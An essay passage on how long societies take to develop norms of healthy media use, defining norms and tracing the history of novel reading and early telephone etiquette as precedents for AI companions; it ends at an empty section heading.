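# How fast societies develop norms of healthy use for new media technologies

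## What a norm of healthy use is and how to date one

People who take up a new medium have to work out how many hours are too many, when using it is rude, what children may do with it and how much to believe it. Readers of novels faced these questions in the eighteenth century, and telephone subscribers, radio listeners, television viewers, video game players and smartphone owners faced them later. People tended to agree on answers only well after the medium arrived, if they agreed at all. Since the mid-2020s, very large numbers of people have turned to conversational AI systems for company. Nobody knows how long norms around those systems will take to form, and the earlier media are one of the few things to base a guess on.

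Phones at the dinner table show why even a familiar norm is hard to date. The share of American adults who owned a smartphone rose from 35% in May 2011 to 67% in April 2015 and 91% in 2024, where it has stayed, according to *Americans’ Use of Mobile Devices in 2026* (2026), a fact sheet from the US pollster Pew Research Center. Opinion about table manners formed quickly too. In a Pew survey of 3,217 adults from mid-2014, 88% thought it was generally not OK to use a cellphone at a family dinner (Rainie and Zickuhr, *Americans’ Views on Mobile Etiquette*, 2015).

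Many parents still use phones at family meals. *Phones frequently come to family dinner for parents and kids alike* (Rajalakshmi, 2026) describes a University of Arizona study of families with children aged 4 to 10. Of the 357 parents who took part, 64.2% said they had used a smartphone to play, text or browse during their most recent family meal, according to *Study* (2026), an article in the magazine Reason on the same research. This survey and the 2014 one asked different people different questions some years apart, so the comparison is rough. But if these parents held the same views as Americans in general did in 2014, when 88% agreed with the rule against using phones at family dinner, then at least 52% of them (88 + 64.2 − 100) had just broken a rule they agreed with.

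So does a norm against phones at dinner exist? That depends on what one means by a norm.

### What counts as a norm

According to the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri in *The Grammar of Society* (2006), a social norm exists when enough people know a rule and the kind of situation it covers, expect enough others to follow it, and expect enough others to think that one ought to follow it. They must also prefer to follow the rule on condition that those expectations hold.

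The last condition is the most important, and we can test for it by asking what a person would do if everybody else stopped. Bicchieri's example of a practice that fails the test is brushing one's teeth. Nearly everyone does it, but not because other people do, so it is a shared habit. A diner who keeps her phone in her bag only as long as the others do is following a norm, whereas one who would keep it there whatever they did has a habit or perhaps a moral conviction.

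Bicchieri also separates social norms from conventions, such as which side of the road to drive on, where people mainly want to do what others do. She classes rules of etiquette as conventions, but a rule against phones at dinner fits her account of social norms because the diners' interests conflict. Each diner might like to glance at a message while the others pay attention, yet everyone may prefer a dinner where nobody glances to one where everybody does. Game theorists call this a mixed-motive game, of which the Prisoner's Dilemma is the best-known example. In Bicchieri's theory, a norm turns such a game into a coordination problem, since each person now wants to hold back as long as enough others will. The norm breaks down when people stop expecting restraint from others and go back to suiting themselves.

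That fits the phone case well. In Rainie and Zickuhr's survey, 86% of cellphone owners said that someone else in the group had used a phone at the last social gathering they attended. A social gathering is a wider category than a family dinner, and Pew asked people for their own opinion, which differs slightly from what they expect others to think. With those caveats, Americans in 2014 seem to have had plenty of reason to believe that others disapproved but very little to believe that others would comply.

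Unlike norms, laws carry formal penalties. Breaking a norm can bring anything from gossip to ostracism, or no sanction at all. Product design differs from both laws and norms. An app that locks at nine in the evening limits its user regardless of what anyone expects, and the next update can remove the limit. The same advice can include both product settings and potential norms. The American Academy of Pediatrics' *When the Phone Comes Between Us* suggests small changes to families, including turning off nonessential notifications, which is a setting, and phone-free routines around meals and bedtime, which could become norms if enough households came to expect them of one another.

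A norm of healthy use is a shared informal rule about who should use a medium, when, how much or for what. Private regret doesn't qualify. *About half of Americans say they spend too much time* (Anderson, 2026) reports that 53% of US adults, and 70% of those under 30, say they spend too much time on their smartphone. These answers express dissatisfaction, but they don't show that people agree on how much use would be right or hold one another to a rule.

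People also acquire media literacy as they get used to a medium, and it is easy to confuse with a norm. It is the learned skill of judging what a medium shows, how it affects its user and what its makers want. The Frailest Thing's *New Media and the Recurring Crisis of Norms* quotes the historian Carolyn Marvin, who wrote that new media can weaken a society's "customary tests for truth and deception", so that people have to improvise new ones out of old practices. Media literacy consists largely of having such tests. Unlike a norm, it can belong to one person alone, and it does not guarantee restraint. Someone may understand that a feed exists to hold her attention and still read it in bed until two in the morning.

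### Four dates

Four dates can be used to compare how quickly norms formed for media as different as novels and smartphones. Mass reach is the date by which about a quarter of the relevant population uses the medium, and the other dates are measured from it. The first rule is the date when influential people, such as doctors, teachers or etiquette writers, first widely publish a rule of use. Majority agreement is the date when most people asked say they accept the rule. Settled practice is the date when most people follow the rule or nobody seriously disputes it anymore.

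These are a working measure, with thresholds chosen for convenience. They don't directly capture the expectations Bicchieri describes, because old surveys seldom asked what people thought their neighbours would do. Their advantage is that historical sources sometimes contain them.

Suppose a gadget called the pocket viewer went on sale in 1950, and people then developed a rule against using it at meals.

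| Date | What happens (invented) | Years since mass reach |
|---|---|---|
| Mass reach | 1954: a quarter of adults own a viewer | 0 |
| First rule | 1957: a national doctors' association tells families to keep it off the table | 3 |
| Majority agreement | 1966: 58% of people in a poll accept the rule | 12 |
| Settled practice | 1979: household diaries show most families eating without it | 25 |

The norm took 25 years to settle. If the 1979 diaries had shown most families still watching at meals, and no later evidence had survived, the entry would have to be "more than 25 years". Such a case is called unfinished, meaning that the outcome had not happened when observation ended, so only a minimum duration is known. The other entries are also less certain than they look. If 1966 was the first year anyone ran such a poll, agreement may have come long before. The doctors of 1957 probably did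 not invent the rule, since the norms that interest theorists, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms*, are those that emerge from people's dealings with one another without planning or design. The date of a first rule is the date it was published, which may be well after the first families adopted it, or even before the medium reached a quarter of the population.

In the real case of phones at the dinner table, smartphones had mass reach by May 2011 at the latest, because ownership had already passed a quarter when Pew first asked. Majority agreement came by mid-2014 at the latest. Settled practice is still missing, so the case is unfinished after about fifteen years. However, the 2014 question covered cellphones of every kind, and 62% of American adults already had one in October 2002. Counting from then, the minimum is more than twenty years. The count could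 even start with the ordinary telephone, since The Frailest Thing repeats a 1905 complaint from the magazine *Telephony* about guests who rang to answer a dinner invitation during the dinner itself. The choice of starting date depends on how new one takes the problem to be, which facts about phones can't settle, so a duration is of little use unless the choice behind it is stated.

### How a date can mislead

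The most obvious mistake is to assume that people follow the rules they state. Bicchieri describes a culture in which many people sincerely condemn bribery and the law forbids it, yet bribery is widespread. A historian who had only a poll from that culture would see that most people opposed bribery and might conclude that it had ended. For older media, often only published advice and a few opinion surveys survive, so there is a considerable risk of dating settled practice too early.

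Whether a poll finds majority agreement also depends on its wording. In a British survey, YouGov's *Four in ten Brits think phones at dinner are "unacceptable"*, no age group had a majority that found it acceptable to answer a call, send a text or check social media at the table, yet only four in ten respondents rejected phone use there in any circumstance. Only a mild version of the rule, then, has majority agreement. *Phones at the dinner table* (2016) describes a University of Michigan survey of 1,163 people aged 8 to 88, in which attitudes depended heavily on what the person was doing with the phone and who else was at the table. This probably explains the difference between the two YouGov results. People may be converging on a rule more complicated than "no phones", which is harder to detect in a poll. The Arizona researchers were surprised to find that a parent's media use at the meal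 did not predict the child's, which also suggests that most households do not enforce a single rule for everybody.

The meaning of "healthy" also changes. In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, the psychologist Amy Orben (2020) lists the harms that critics and researchers have attributed to successive media: reckless and immoral behaviour to novels, anxiety to radio (Mary Preston's study of 1941), maladjustment to comic books, aggression to video games and depression to smartphones. She remarks that many parents today would be happy for their children to listen to radio dramas instead of using their phones. The American Academy of Pediatrics now asks families whether the content suits the child, whether media calms the child or keeps them from learning to calm down, what it crowds out, and whether the family talks about it. Critics of novels would have recognised the question about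 content, but the one about calming down might have puzzled them.

For dating, this means a rule has to be judged by the standards of its own time. If doctors warn against a programme because it frightens children, and two generations later parents recommend it as quiet and imaginative, people have dropped the old rule rather than settled on it.

The end of public concern about a medium does not necessarily mean that a norm of healthy use has developed. People may have formed good habits, stopped minding bad ones, or stopped using the medium. According to Orben, such concerns usually end when a newer technology draws them away, which is what displacement means here. Public concern about radio and children has practically vanished, perhaps because families learned to manage the radio, but it may also have been displaced.

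### Moral panics and the cycle of technology panics

Two theories deal with the worry itself. The older is the sociologist Stanley Cohen's theory of moral panic, set out in *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972), which examined the British reaction to seaside fights between two youth subcultures, the Mods and the Rockers. In his account, a condition, episode or group comes to look like a threat to society's values. The mass media present it in stereotyped form, editors, bishops and politicians take up positions against it, and accredited experts offer diagnoses and cures. The perceived threat then disappears, sinks from view, or gets worse and becomes more visible. Some panics are soon forgotten, while others change laws or even how a society sees itself.

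Cohen's model explains well why alarm grows so quickly and who benefits, but it explains less about what people do afterwards at home. Critcher (2008), in *Moral Panic Analysis*, compares it with an American version by Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda, which divides the consequences of a panic into institutional legacy (new laws, agencies or professions) and "normative transformation", a shift in ideas about which behaviour is acceptable. Normative transformation is the closest either model comes to describing how a norm forms, but Goode and Ben-Yehuda don't explain how the shift happens or how long it takes. Critcher reports that critics fault both models for, among other things, being vague about outcomes.

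Calling the alarm over a new medium a "moral panic" prejudges whether the alarm is justified. Garland (2008), in *On the concept of moral panic*, points out that the label asserts that a reaction is out of proportion to the problem, and that it almost always comes from outsiders, who are sometimes wrong. His example is Philip Jenkins, who had spent a decade arguing that various social menaces were overblown and set out to show the same of child pornography on the internet, but concluded that it was a real and neglected problem. Orben's term, "technology panic", is safer in this respect because she defines it by the intensity of the public's worry and leaves open whether the worry is justified.

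Her theory is a cycle with four stages. In the first, a medium spreads, takes up more of children's time, and gets blamed for some trend that already worries people. She thinks technological determinism, the belief that technology changes society but society can do little to steer technology, encourages this blame. In one study she cites, 53% of policymakers agreed that technology is an autonomous force that cannot be stopped. In the second stage, politicians take up the cause, which has few downsides for them, and ask scientists for answers. In the third, which is central to the theory, researchers lack a shared theory of media, so they start from nothing and ask whether the new medium as a whole harms children as a whole. They get to differences of age, temperament and content only later, even though film researchers were already studying age, gender and predisposition in 1933. In the fourth,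 the evidence comes too late to guide policy, a newer medium appears, and attention and funding move to it.

The cycle explains well why research repeats itself, and it suggests that experts may publish the first rules years before they have adequate evidence. It is incomplete as an account of norms because its actors are politicians, scientists and a worried public, and it has no stage in which families and friends work out rules among themselves. Orben says only that the old technology ends up as "an uneventful part of everyday life". If informal rules form, they do so on the way to that point, when her cycle is already describing the next medium.

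## Novels, 1740 to 1900

The novel is the oldest of the six media, and its norms of healthy use are the hardest to date. Nobody polled eighteenth-century readers on how much fiction was too much. Most of the evidence comes from moralists, reviewers and booksellers, who all had reasons to exaggerate, so the alarm about novels is much easier to date than readers' habits.

### What was new

Long prose stories were already old when Samuel Richardson's *Pamela* appeared in 1740, but over the following decades many more people gained access to them. Novels were expensive to buy in Britain, but circulating libraries rented them out cheaply, one volume at a time. These libraries bought most copies of a typical novel, and the short love stories of the previous century grew longer to suit them, according to *This Pestiferous Reading* (Kelly, 1985). The libraries ranged from elegant rooms in Bath to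 village shops where apprentices, housewives and servants picked through a shelf of frayed volumes. Books stayed expensive to buy until steam printing in the mid-nineteenth century, according to *Shared Words*, a Washington Examiner review of a book by the literary historian Abigail Williams.

The German book trade also grew quickly. The University of Alberta's *Wittmann, summary*, a set of notes on an essay by the book historian Reinhard Wittmann, reports that the number of titles at the Leipzig book fair rose from 1,384 in 1775 to 3,906 in 1800. Novels rose from 2.6% of titles in 1740 to 11.7% in 1800, or about 460 novels that year. Books also became about nine times as expensive, and many readers turned to lending libraries.

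In the 1970s the German historian Rolf Engelsing argued that the way people read also changed around 1800. In his account, families had owned a few books, mostly religious, and read them aloud again and again, which he called intensive reading. People then moved to extensive reading, going through many texts once each, quickly and alone. If he was right, the people who worried about novels had a real change to worry about. A father could easily supervise a Bible reading at which everyone knew the text, but not a daughter who had a different rented volume in her room every week.

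Critics have questioned parts of Engelsing's description. Wittmann himself did not think extensive reading replaced the old way quickly or completely, according to the University of Alberta's *Wittmann*, though he thought it gradually became the norm. Some of the keenest novel readers also read very intensively. The Hanoverian official August Wilhelm Rehberg recalled spending four weeks in tears over Goethe's *Werther* at seventeen, and a royal physician of 46 needed a fortnight's rest between its first and second parts. Reading aloud continued alongside silent reading and grew enormously with literacy in eighteenth-century England, according to Williams's research, reported in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Social Life of Books* (2017). Williams found that most Britons read only parts of books, in extracts and abridgements. Engelsing's description probably fits a fairly small group of readers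 before 1800 and a much larger one in the nineteenth century.

### What people complained about

Samuel Johnson set out the basic worry about novels in 1750, in the fourth issue of *The Rambler*. He argued that readers were unlikely to copy the old romances, which were so remote from ordinary life, but that the new fiction described people they might meet. He thought its main readers were the young, the ignorant and the idle, who would take it as a guide to behaviour. He wanted novelists to be careful about which parts of life they made attractive.

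Later English critics were less measured. In an often reprinted 1779 essay, the clergyman Vicesimus Knox linked the spread of novels to the corruption of the age and claimed that fifty years earlier there was "scarcely a Novel in the kingdom". *The Evils of Adultery and Prostitution* (1792), published anonymously, blamed novels for girls neglecting their health and for a rise in elopements, and expressed shock that even servant girls knew the fashionable titles. A correspondent of the *Gentleman's Magazine* complained in 1793 that the tailor's daughter now talked of "swains and sentiments" as easily as a lady. Kelly finds that by 1797 critics had made all the main points and were repeating them.

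Kelly argues that the quarrel was about class. Novels had conveyed aristocratic manners since the seventeenth century, and the professional and upper-middle classes, who read most of them, feared that aristocratic vices would spread down the social scale. This accounts well for why critics complained so much about charming rakes and social climbing. It also explains why the novel's liberal defenders and conservative opponents objected to much the same books.

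The alarm was louder in Germany, and it was mainly about new groups of readers. German writers complained of *Lesesucht* (reading addiction) and *Lesewut* (reading rage) far more often than English writers complained of a rage for novels (Mäkinen 2013, *Leselust, Goût de la Lecture, Love of Reading*). The supposed sufferers were women, the young and the lower classes, because people believed the uneducated lacked the self-control to read daily without harm. Witnesses in the 1790s described people reading in the street, in the bath and at meals. Critics feared that readers would lose the habit of work or take to masturbation, and some compared lending libraries to brothels.

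Wrage's *Jene Fabrik der Bücher* traces the debate over reading mania partly to the Enlightenment's own philosophers and educators, who distrusted fiction. Mäkinen notes that some historians regard the debate as a reactionary plot to put the lower classes back in their place, which therefore seems too simple. The mania itself must have been small in absolute terms. The Alberta notes give 1.5% as the literate share of Germany's population in the 1790s. This is implausibly low for people who could read at all, and is probably an estimate of those who read books regularly. If so, the "epidemic" involved one or two people in a hundred.

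The sociologist Frank Furedi argues in *Moral Panic and Reading* (2016) that writing has aroused moral concern since its invention, and that fears about its effect on readers keep coming back, sometimes as moral panics. This suggests that novels were not uniquely alarming. His argument doesn't explain why alarm about novels peaked in the 1780s and 1790s, but the spread of lending libraries to new readers probably does.

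### Werther

Johann Wolfgang Goethe's *The Sorrows of Young Werther*, which went on sale at the Leipzig autumn fair of 1774, is a novel in letters about a young man who loves a woman promised to someone else and kills himself. The first version ran to about thirty editions by 1790, according to *Wertherfieber* (Sauerland, 2010). Admirers dressed in Werther's blue coat and yellow waistcoat and made pilgrimages to the grave in Wetzlar of a lawyer, Karl Wilhelm Jerusalem, which they treated as Werther's. After the grave was levelled in 1779, a local innkeeper built a substitute in his garden and profited from it.

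People often misdescribe the famous Leipzig ban. *Verbotene Bücher*, an 1882 article by Wustmann, printed the original documents. On 23 January 1775 the dean of the theology faculty, Johann August Ernesti, asked the city's book commission to stop sales of the novel. He called it a defence of suicide that might lead weak people, especially women, astray. A week later Carl Andreas Bel, the university's man on the commission, agreed to a ban, though he remarked that it seemed rather late because the book had already spread so widely. Any bookseller or printer who sold it now risked a fine of ten thalers, but the order did not prohibit owning or reading it. Twenty-eight members of the trade signed, the last of them Weygand, who had published the novel and went on to print three more editions. The commission never lifted the ban.

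Almost immediately, a satirical poem exaggerated the fine to a hundred thalers, and a nineteenth-century historian repeated that figure as fact. Pessimists Archive, a newsletter that collects old alarms about new media, reports in *The 1774 Novel Blamed for Youth Suicide* (2024) that Leipzig also banned the Werther costume, but Wustmann's three documents concern only the book.

Mestas (2023), in *The 'Werther Effect' of Goethe's Werther*, searched digitised German, Austrian and Swiss newspapers from 1774 onwards for evidence of copycat suicides and got 7,473 results. Only twelve articles described a particular suicide as an imitation of Werther, and these yielded eight cases, dated between 1780 and 1903, that earlier scholars had missed. Far more articles simply asserted that there was an epidemic.

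The evidence linking individual suicides to *The Sorrows of Young Werther* is mostly thin. Usually someone had found the novel near the body, or the dead person had mentioned it in a note. Earlier scholars had collected 19 suicides attributed to the book, but by Pessimists Archive's count, 10 of those attributions rest only on the person having owned it, which proves very little because it was a bestseller. A few cases are stronger, such as that of a 17-year-old in Kiel in 1777 who left a note asking for a burial like Werther's. A sceptical writer in Leipzig remarked in 1783 that everyone had expected young people to die in every city every year, and that so far not one had.

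Mestas acknowledges the limits of her search. One newspaper announced in 1777 that it was withholding further cases to spare the families, and others may have done the same without announcing it. There are no reliable suicide figures for the period, so nobody can check whether the total rose. Some imitation seems likely, but there is no proof of an epidemic.

In 1775, the Berlin publisher Friedrich Nicolai responded to *Werther* with a version in which Werther survives, marries Lotte and eventually takes up gardening. A newspaper proposed commissioning a novel against suicide. Goethe himself issued a revised text in 1787, reportedly to make readers identify less with his hero. Like the ban on sales, these efforts targeted the supply of fiction, while rules about reading it developed elsewhere and more slowly.

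### How rules and skills formed

Published rules about reading are older than the novel. In *‘The gay part of reading’*, Orgis quotes a 1639 English translation of a French conduct book, which warned that readers take on the character of what they read, as bodies take on the qualities of food. Moralists concluded that women and the young should avoid entertaining romances. By the eighteenth century, advice on reading had become one of the largest parts of English conduct books for women. It is hard to tell from these books how many women followed the advice, but the fact that writers kept repeating it suggests that many didn't.

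Families took a more practical approach and read together. According to Times Higher Education's *The Social Life of Books*, which summarises Williams's account, people were anxious to keep the vulnerable from privately reading anything unfit to read aloud. The person reading aloud could skip passages. Of the responses to novels in this period, reading together came closest to a norm in Bicchieri's sense, because it depended on what others in the room expected. Families could do it without a theory of how novels affect the mind, but anyone could easily take a small rented volume upstairs and read it alone.

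Reading societies, which were especially common in Germany, applied some of the same group pressure to adults. *About a Reading Society in Lüneburg*, from German History Intersections, describes one with 90 to 100 members that bought 300 to 400 books a year. One member boasted that knowledge refined manners, then warned that "false" reading was dangerous for women and ordinary people. Around 1800, governments restricted such societies because they were independent, and the more anonymous lending libraries flourished in their place. The authorities had therefore discouraged the more supervised kind of reading.

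Meanwhile, readers were getting better at telling novels apart. Two London journals, the *Monthly Review* (1749) and the *Critical Review* (1756), regularly reviewed new books. In 1797 a reader of the *Monthly Magazine* mocked those who suffered from "novellophobia" and sorted fiction into types. The reader doubted historical romances, considered gothic "hobgoblin" stories trash, and thought philosophical novels taught liberal ideas better than a thousand sermons. Two years later Johann Adam Bergk published a German manual on the art of reading books. Unlike Knox's advice, these early lessons in media literacy assumed that people would read fiction and should learn to do it well.

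Ivan Turgenev turned the same idea into a story in his novella *Faust* (1855). A mother who fears anything that might stir the imagination raises her daughter without a single poem or novel. The daughter grows up clever and well informed. After marrying, she hears a neighbour read Goethe's *Faust* aloud, falls in love with him and dies. Towheed, in *Evaluating negative representations of reading*, places the novella in the 1850s debate over mass literacy and notes that Turgenev refuses to endorse either side. Turgenev does show how someone might be more vulnerable to fiction for lack of practice with it, though as a novelist he had an interest in thinking so.

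Novels became accepted in Britain with Sir Walter Scott, whose first novel appeared in 1814. He was conservative, learned and enormously popular, and Kelly credits him with turning opinion. Commercial towns took longer. In August 1821 a Liverpool magazine printed the supposedly true story of a young businessman reduced to beggary by novels, and two weeks later another of its writers compared "unlimited indulgence" in them to excessive drinking. Drinkers were already familiar with the idea of a moderate amount, so the comparison, taken literally, would allow an occasional novel.

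Public libraries later tried to put something like this into practice. Once taxpayers were funding them, critics in Britain and the United States asked why public money should buy novels, which made up most of what people borrowed. Many librarians answered that readers who started with stories might move on to better books. In the 1890s a number of American libraries adopted a "two-book" system, which let a borrower take out a second volume as long as it wasn't fiction. The rule limited borrowers to one novel at a time, but they could follow it without being persuaded that they should read less fiction.

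By then the alarm had moved to cheaper fiction and younger readers. American newspapers routinely blamed dime novels, which were sensational paperbacks, for crimes by boys. Pessimists Archive's *Too Much Too Much* (2021) quotes a New York Times report on a boy from a good family who "yearned to be a bandit". The British equivalents were called penny dreadfuls. According to Recollections, a shop's blog and a weak source, an official inquiry of 1888 noted that young offenders often had them in their bedrooms. Most other boys had them too, so this does not show that the books caused crime, just as copies of *Werther* found beside the dead do not show that the novel caused their deaths.

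Respectable novels, on the other hand, were being set for examinations by 1874, a century after *Werther*. That year, Harvard's first list of set books for its English entrance composition included Oliver Goldsmith's *The Vicar of Wakefield* and Scott's *Ivanhoe*, so an applicant could fail for not having read a novel.

### The four dates

The starting date depends heavily on which population is relevant. According to Mäkinen, the love of reading spread through the European middle class during the eighteenth century and reached urban workers and country people only in the late nineteenth. Nobody counted novel readers, so the ranges below are estimates. The ranges are for a modest rule, that respectable people may read novels if they choose them with some care.

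| Date | British middle class | Years since mass reach |
|---|---|---|
| Mass reach | about 1770 to 1790 | 0 |
| First rule | 1639 (romances) to 1779 (Knox on novels) | from 150 before to 10 after |
| Majority agreement | about 1814 to 1830 | 25 to 60 |
| Settled practice | about 1874 to 1900, for adults | 85 to 130 |

The entry for majority agreement is the least certain, because it is based on the tone of magazines rather than a poll. The last entry might be too late, since most middle-class households had probably stopped arguing about novels well before Harvard first set an exam on them. Some resistance lasted longer, and in 1898 an Austrian newspaper was still blaming *Werther* for thousands of suicides. Working-class readers reached mass use perhaps between 1860 and 1890, so at most 40 years had passed by 1900. Their norms were still unsettled then, since the dime-novel scare was still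 going on.

None of these dates marks the arrival of a norm of moderate use, and I can find no sign that one ever formed. People came to agree, roughly, on which novels were worth reading and which were unsuitable for children, but they stopped asking how much reading was too much. Modern advice treats as too few the same hours of reading that Knox would have wanted to limit. Open Forum's *The disreputable birth of the novel* describes a current campaign that urges people to read more, including novels, and cites research linking fiction to wellbeing.

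## The telephone, 1876 to 1940

People needed manners for the telephone almost at once because a call always involved someone else, who might be bored, interrupted or offended, whereas a novel reader could break every rule in private. Of the older media, the telephone is the one built on conversation, so it is the nearest precedent for AI companions, even though the voice at the other end was human.

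Telephone companies wrote many of the first rules for using the telephone, whereas moralists and clergymen had told people how to read novels. For decades, the companies discouraged friendly chat.

### A tool for business

Alexander Graham Bell introduced his telephone in March 1876, and by 1900 Americans had more than a million of them, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Texting Isn't the First New Technology Thought to Impair Social Skills*. At first, telephone companies sold it mainly to businesses. Physicians and drugstores took orders by telephone, and business owners put one at home so people could reach them quickly. When companies did market to households, they promoted the telephone for errands. A 1904 salesmen's handbook, quoted by Small Home Gazette (2019), recommended a home telephone because it "shops in all weather, corrects mistakes, and hastens deliveries".

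The sociologist Claude Fischer did the main research on what happened next. His article "Touch Someone" (1988; published in French as *Gardez le contact!*, 1990) argues that the telephone's promoters regarded it as a descendant of the telegraph and assumed that people would use it the same way, not for gossip. Many telephone company managers had come from the telegraph business. In an interview for WNYC Studios' *Smooth Operator*, Fischer described notices in company directories that told customers to keep their calls brief and practical.

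Telephone companies also had a commercial reason to discourage chatting. Where customers paid a flat rate for local calls, a long chat earned the company almost nothing and kept the line busy. Critics outside the industry were contemptuous of the people they imagined chatting, and one warned against the "exchange of twaddle between foolish women". Michèle Martin, who wrote a history of women and the early telephone, told Smithsonian magazine that businessmen forbade their wives to use the line in case it interfered with work.

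In 1909 a telephone company manager surveyed his customers' calls and disapprovingly classed 30% of them as "idle gossip", which lasted seven and a half minutes on average. At least some managers therefore knew that customers were using the telephone to chat years before the industry decided to encourage it.

### How the companies came round

Fischer extended this work in *America Calling* (1992), a history of the American telephone up to 1940. Reed (2000), in *Book Review*, describes three kinds of evidence in it. Fischer used company documents and advertisements to follow what the industry wanted people to do. He ran regressions on census and voter records to see where and among whom the telephone spread. He also studied three towns in northern California through local newspapers, government files and telephone records. According to Bicycle Research Project (2013), he interviewed 35 elderly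 residents there about their memories. Reed thought the sampling of some documents questionable. The advertisements are good evidence of company policy but poor evidence of what callers talked about. Evidence of that comes more from the interviews and from company surveys like the one from 1909.

The best single document of the change is a speech that Arthur Page, head of publicity at the telephone company AT&T, gave to its commercial managers in June 1928. In *Public Relations and Sales* (1928), Page mocked the old view that customers should not use the telephone for "frivolous conversation", comparing it to car makers advertising "Please do not take this car out" except on a serious errand. He thought the message had worked too well, since the public now saw the home telephone as "a necessity and not to be trifled with".

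Page's immediate aim was to sell comfort, which meant more telephones in more rooms. He told the managers about a friend who was remodelling his house and thought two telephones were plenty until a company representative visited and sold him about six. That year AT&T moved $96,000 of its advertising in women's magazines to this theme. Page was also thinking of the car industry, which by his figures had spent $120 million on advertising in 1927, compared with about $3.5 million for telephones.

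Fischer attributes the change partly to the same rivalry. Americans were buying cars much faster than telephones, and largely for fun. He puts more weight on people from marketing and journalism replacing the telegraph men. The switch was gradual. In 1911 a California company was already telling farmers' wives that they could not be lonesome with its service, and a 1921 Bell advertisement described a family that caught up on gossip by long distance every Thursday night. By 1931 a Bell sales manual was recommending regular calls to keep up a friendship.

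In its abstract, *Gardez le contact!* credits consumers alone with the telephone's social use, despite the industry's resistance. Another article by Fischer, whose abstract Moazedi (2020) reprints, argues that women in effect "appropriated" for personal ends a device that companies marketed first for business and then for housework. These accounts seem right about who invented the practice, but they explain less well why the companies gave in when they did, because customers had been gossiping all along. The companies' management and competition changed in the 1920s. Users contributed mainly by continuing to make social calls for several decades, until the companies saw that these calls could make money.

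The users' victory had two other limits. First, users did not invent every use of the telephone. MacDougall (2006), in *The Wire Devils*, points out that AT&T promoted coast-to-coast calling long before ordinary people showed any interest in it. Second, although the companies failed to dictate what calls were for, they largely shaped how people made them. *Disciplining Telephone Users*, a conference paper covering 1880 to 1920, argues that the companies' advertisements, instructions and corrections by operators "largely succeeded". By the 1920s Americans answered promptly and followed a script when they spoke.

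### Hello, goodbye and dinner invitations

That script included a greeting, for which Thomas Edison favoured "Hello". Etiquette writers disliked the word because it sounded like one ship hailing another, and one critic asked whether anybody would blurt it out at somebody's front door. Emily Post, the best-known American authority on manners, had accepted it by the 1920s.

Post later defended answering with "Hello" on the practical ground that the person who picks up has to speak first, without knowing who is calling. A 1945 edition of her *Etiquette*, quoted in Hartmann's *Reach In and Touch Someone* (2013), explains that "Hello" is "like looking out through the shutters", whereas giving one's name leaves the door open. Callers were expected to identify themselves first, so the person answering could wait to give a name. *Early Telephone Etiquette* describes Bell newspaper advertisements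 from 1916 to 1919 that told customers to say who they were at the start of a call, to say goodbye at the end, and not to talk with a cigar in their mouth.

The rules on who might ring whom changed faster, most clearly for invitations. In 1901 the etiquette writer Annie Randall White called a dinner invitation by telephone "never excusable, save among very intimate friends". A magazine article of 1904, reprinted in Holland's *Telephone Etiquette*, allowed a hostess to leave an invitation with the invited woman's servant, as long as she worded it as carefully as a written note. A punctilious guest would come to the telephone and answer in person. Agnes Morton's *Etiquette*, excerpted in Etiquipedia's *Edwardian Phone Etiquette* (2021), accepted the telephone for all but strictly formal events, but advised writing if there was any doubt that the other person approved. In the 1920s, about a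 quarter of a century after White's near ban, Post dropped the objection and said that custom had removed it.

Britain was probably slower. A blogger searched a handful of British etiquette manuals, some of them from after 1910, and found no advice on the telephone (Digital Telephone Book, *The communication practices of the Victorians ... spiced up with a scandalous divorce*, 2011). The sample is small, but it suggests that the first rules for telephone use can appear at quite different times in different countries.

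Rules about when to call were less successful. In 1898 an article in the *Fortnightly Review* reported that busy subscribers complained of constant trivial calls, and replied that they might as well complain about having to open the front door. Good manners required people to answer quickly, which favoured the caller. In 1929 an American professor was still protesting that the telephone and the car let neighbours turn his leisure into "a series of interruptions". Some families, like the one in the Thursday-night advertisement, avoided the problem by agreeing on a fixed time for calls.

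Bystanders also complained that they couldn't follow a call when they heard only one side of it. In 1880 Mark Twain published a sketch that consisted of his wife's half of a telephone call. People later made the same complaint, more angrily, about mobile phones.

On party lines, which several households shared, a neighbour could lift the receiver and eavesdrop. Small Home Gazette notes that nobody liked this, but that few people paid extra for a private line. Bell's advertisements included advice on manners for shared lines, though there is little evidence of how many people followed it. The problem eventually disappeared along with the shared lines, so a change in equipment probably solved it, rather than better manners.

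### Strangers and suitors

Carolyn Marvin's *When Old Technologies Were New* (1988) examines electric communication in the late nineteenth century, before most homes had any, and focuses less on the machines than on the social boundaries they disturbed. In a passage quoted by The Frailest Thing, she lists what people were really arguing over, including "who is inside and outside, who may speak, who may not". The telephone mattered especially because, according to Marvin, it was the first electric medium to enter the home.

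Her examples, several of which Hartmann retells, are about people getting too close to each other. In 1886 a Kansas newspaper reported that disreputable people were ringing respectable ones every night, using indecent language, and claiming to be at the newspaper's office when asked where they were. Professor Alonzo Jackman worried about the risks of being physically connected by wire to diseased people. Martin describes citizens who blamed hollow telephone wires for an 1885 smallpox epidemic and marched on the exchange with torches and pickaxes.

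Courtship was another worry. A writer in the trade magazine *Electrical World* joked that a suitor could now serenade a young woman by telephone without fear of shotguns and bulldogs. A Jazz Age article dwelt on how a girl could talk to a man while both were in bed, and one early moralist wanted laws against bedroom telephones. These colourful quotations come from professional writers and don't show how many parents were worried or how many girls had a telephone near the bed.

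Marvin also told Smithsonian magazine that the telephone changed ideas of social trust, because people could no longer judge a caller by his face. Swindlers quickly took advantage. One defence was to answer "hello" without giving a name. Another was to ask politely who was calling, which Sternheimer (2015), in *Telephone Etiquette and Social Change*, remembers from a second-grade lesson. The lesson taught media literacy as well as manners, since asking was also a way to check the caller's identity.

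Hartmann disagrees that such fears fade as a medium becomes familiar. She traces the image of the telephone as a sexual threat to women and children from horror films of the 1970s to US congressional hearings on "dial-a-porn" services in the 1980s, a century after the Kansas report. If she is right, displacement shifts news coverage to the newest medium, but some of the old fear remains. But her evidence comes mainly from films, folklore, law and advice books, where frightening stories can persist long after people have stopped being nervous about their own telephones.

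The Old Order Amish, a conservative Protestant community, collectively decided that members could use telephones but not install them at home, so they built small shanties nearby for the phones. This was much closer to a norm of healthy use than anything their neighbours agreed on. It depended on a strong church whose members expected one another to comply, which most Americans did not have.

### Did calling weaken local ties?

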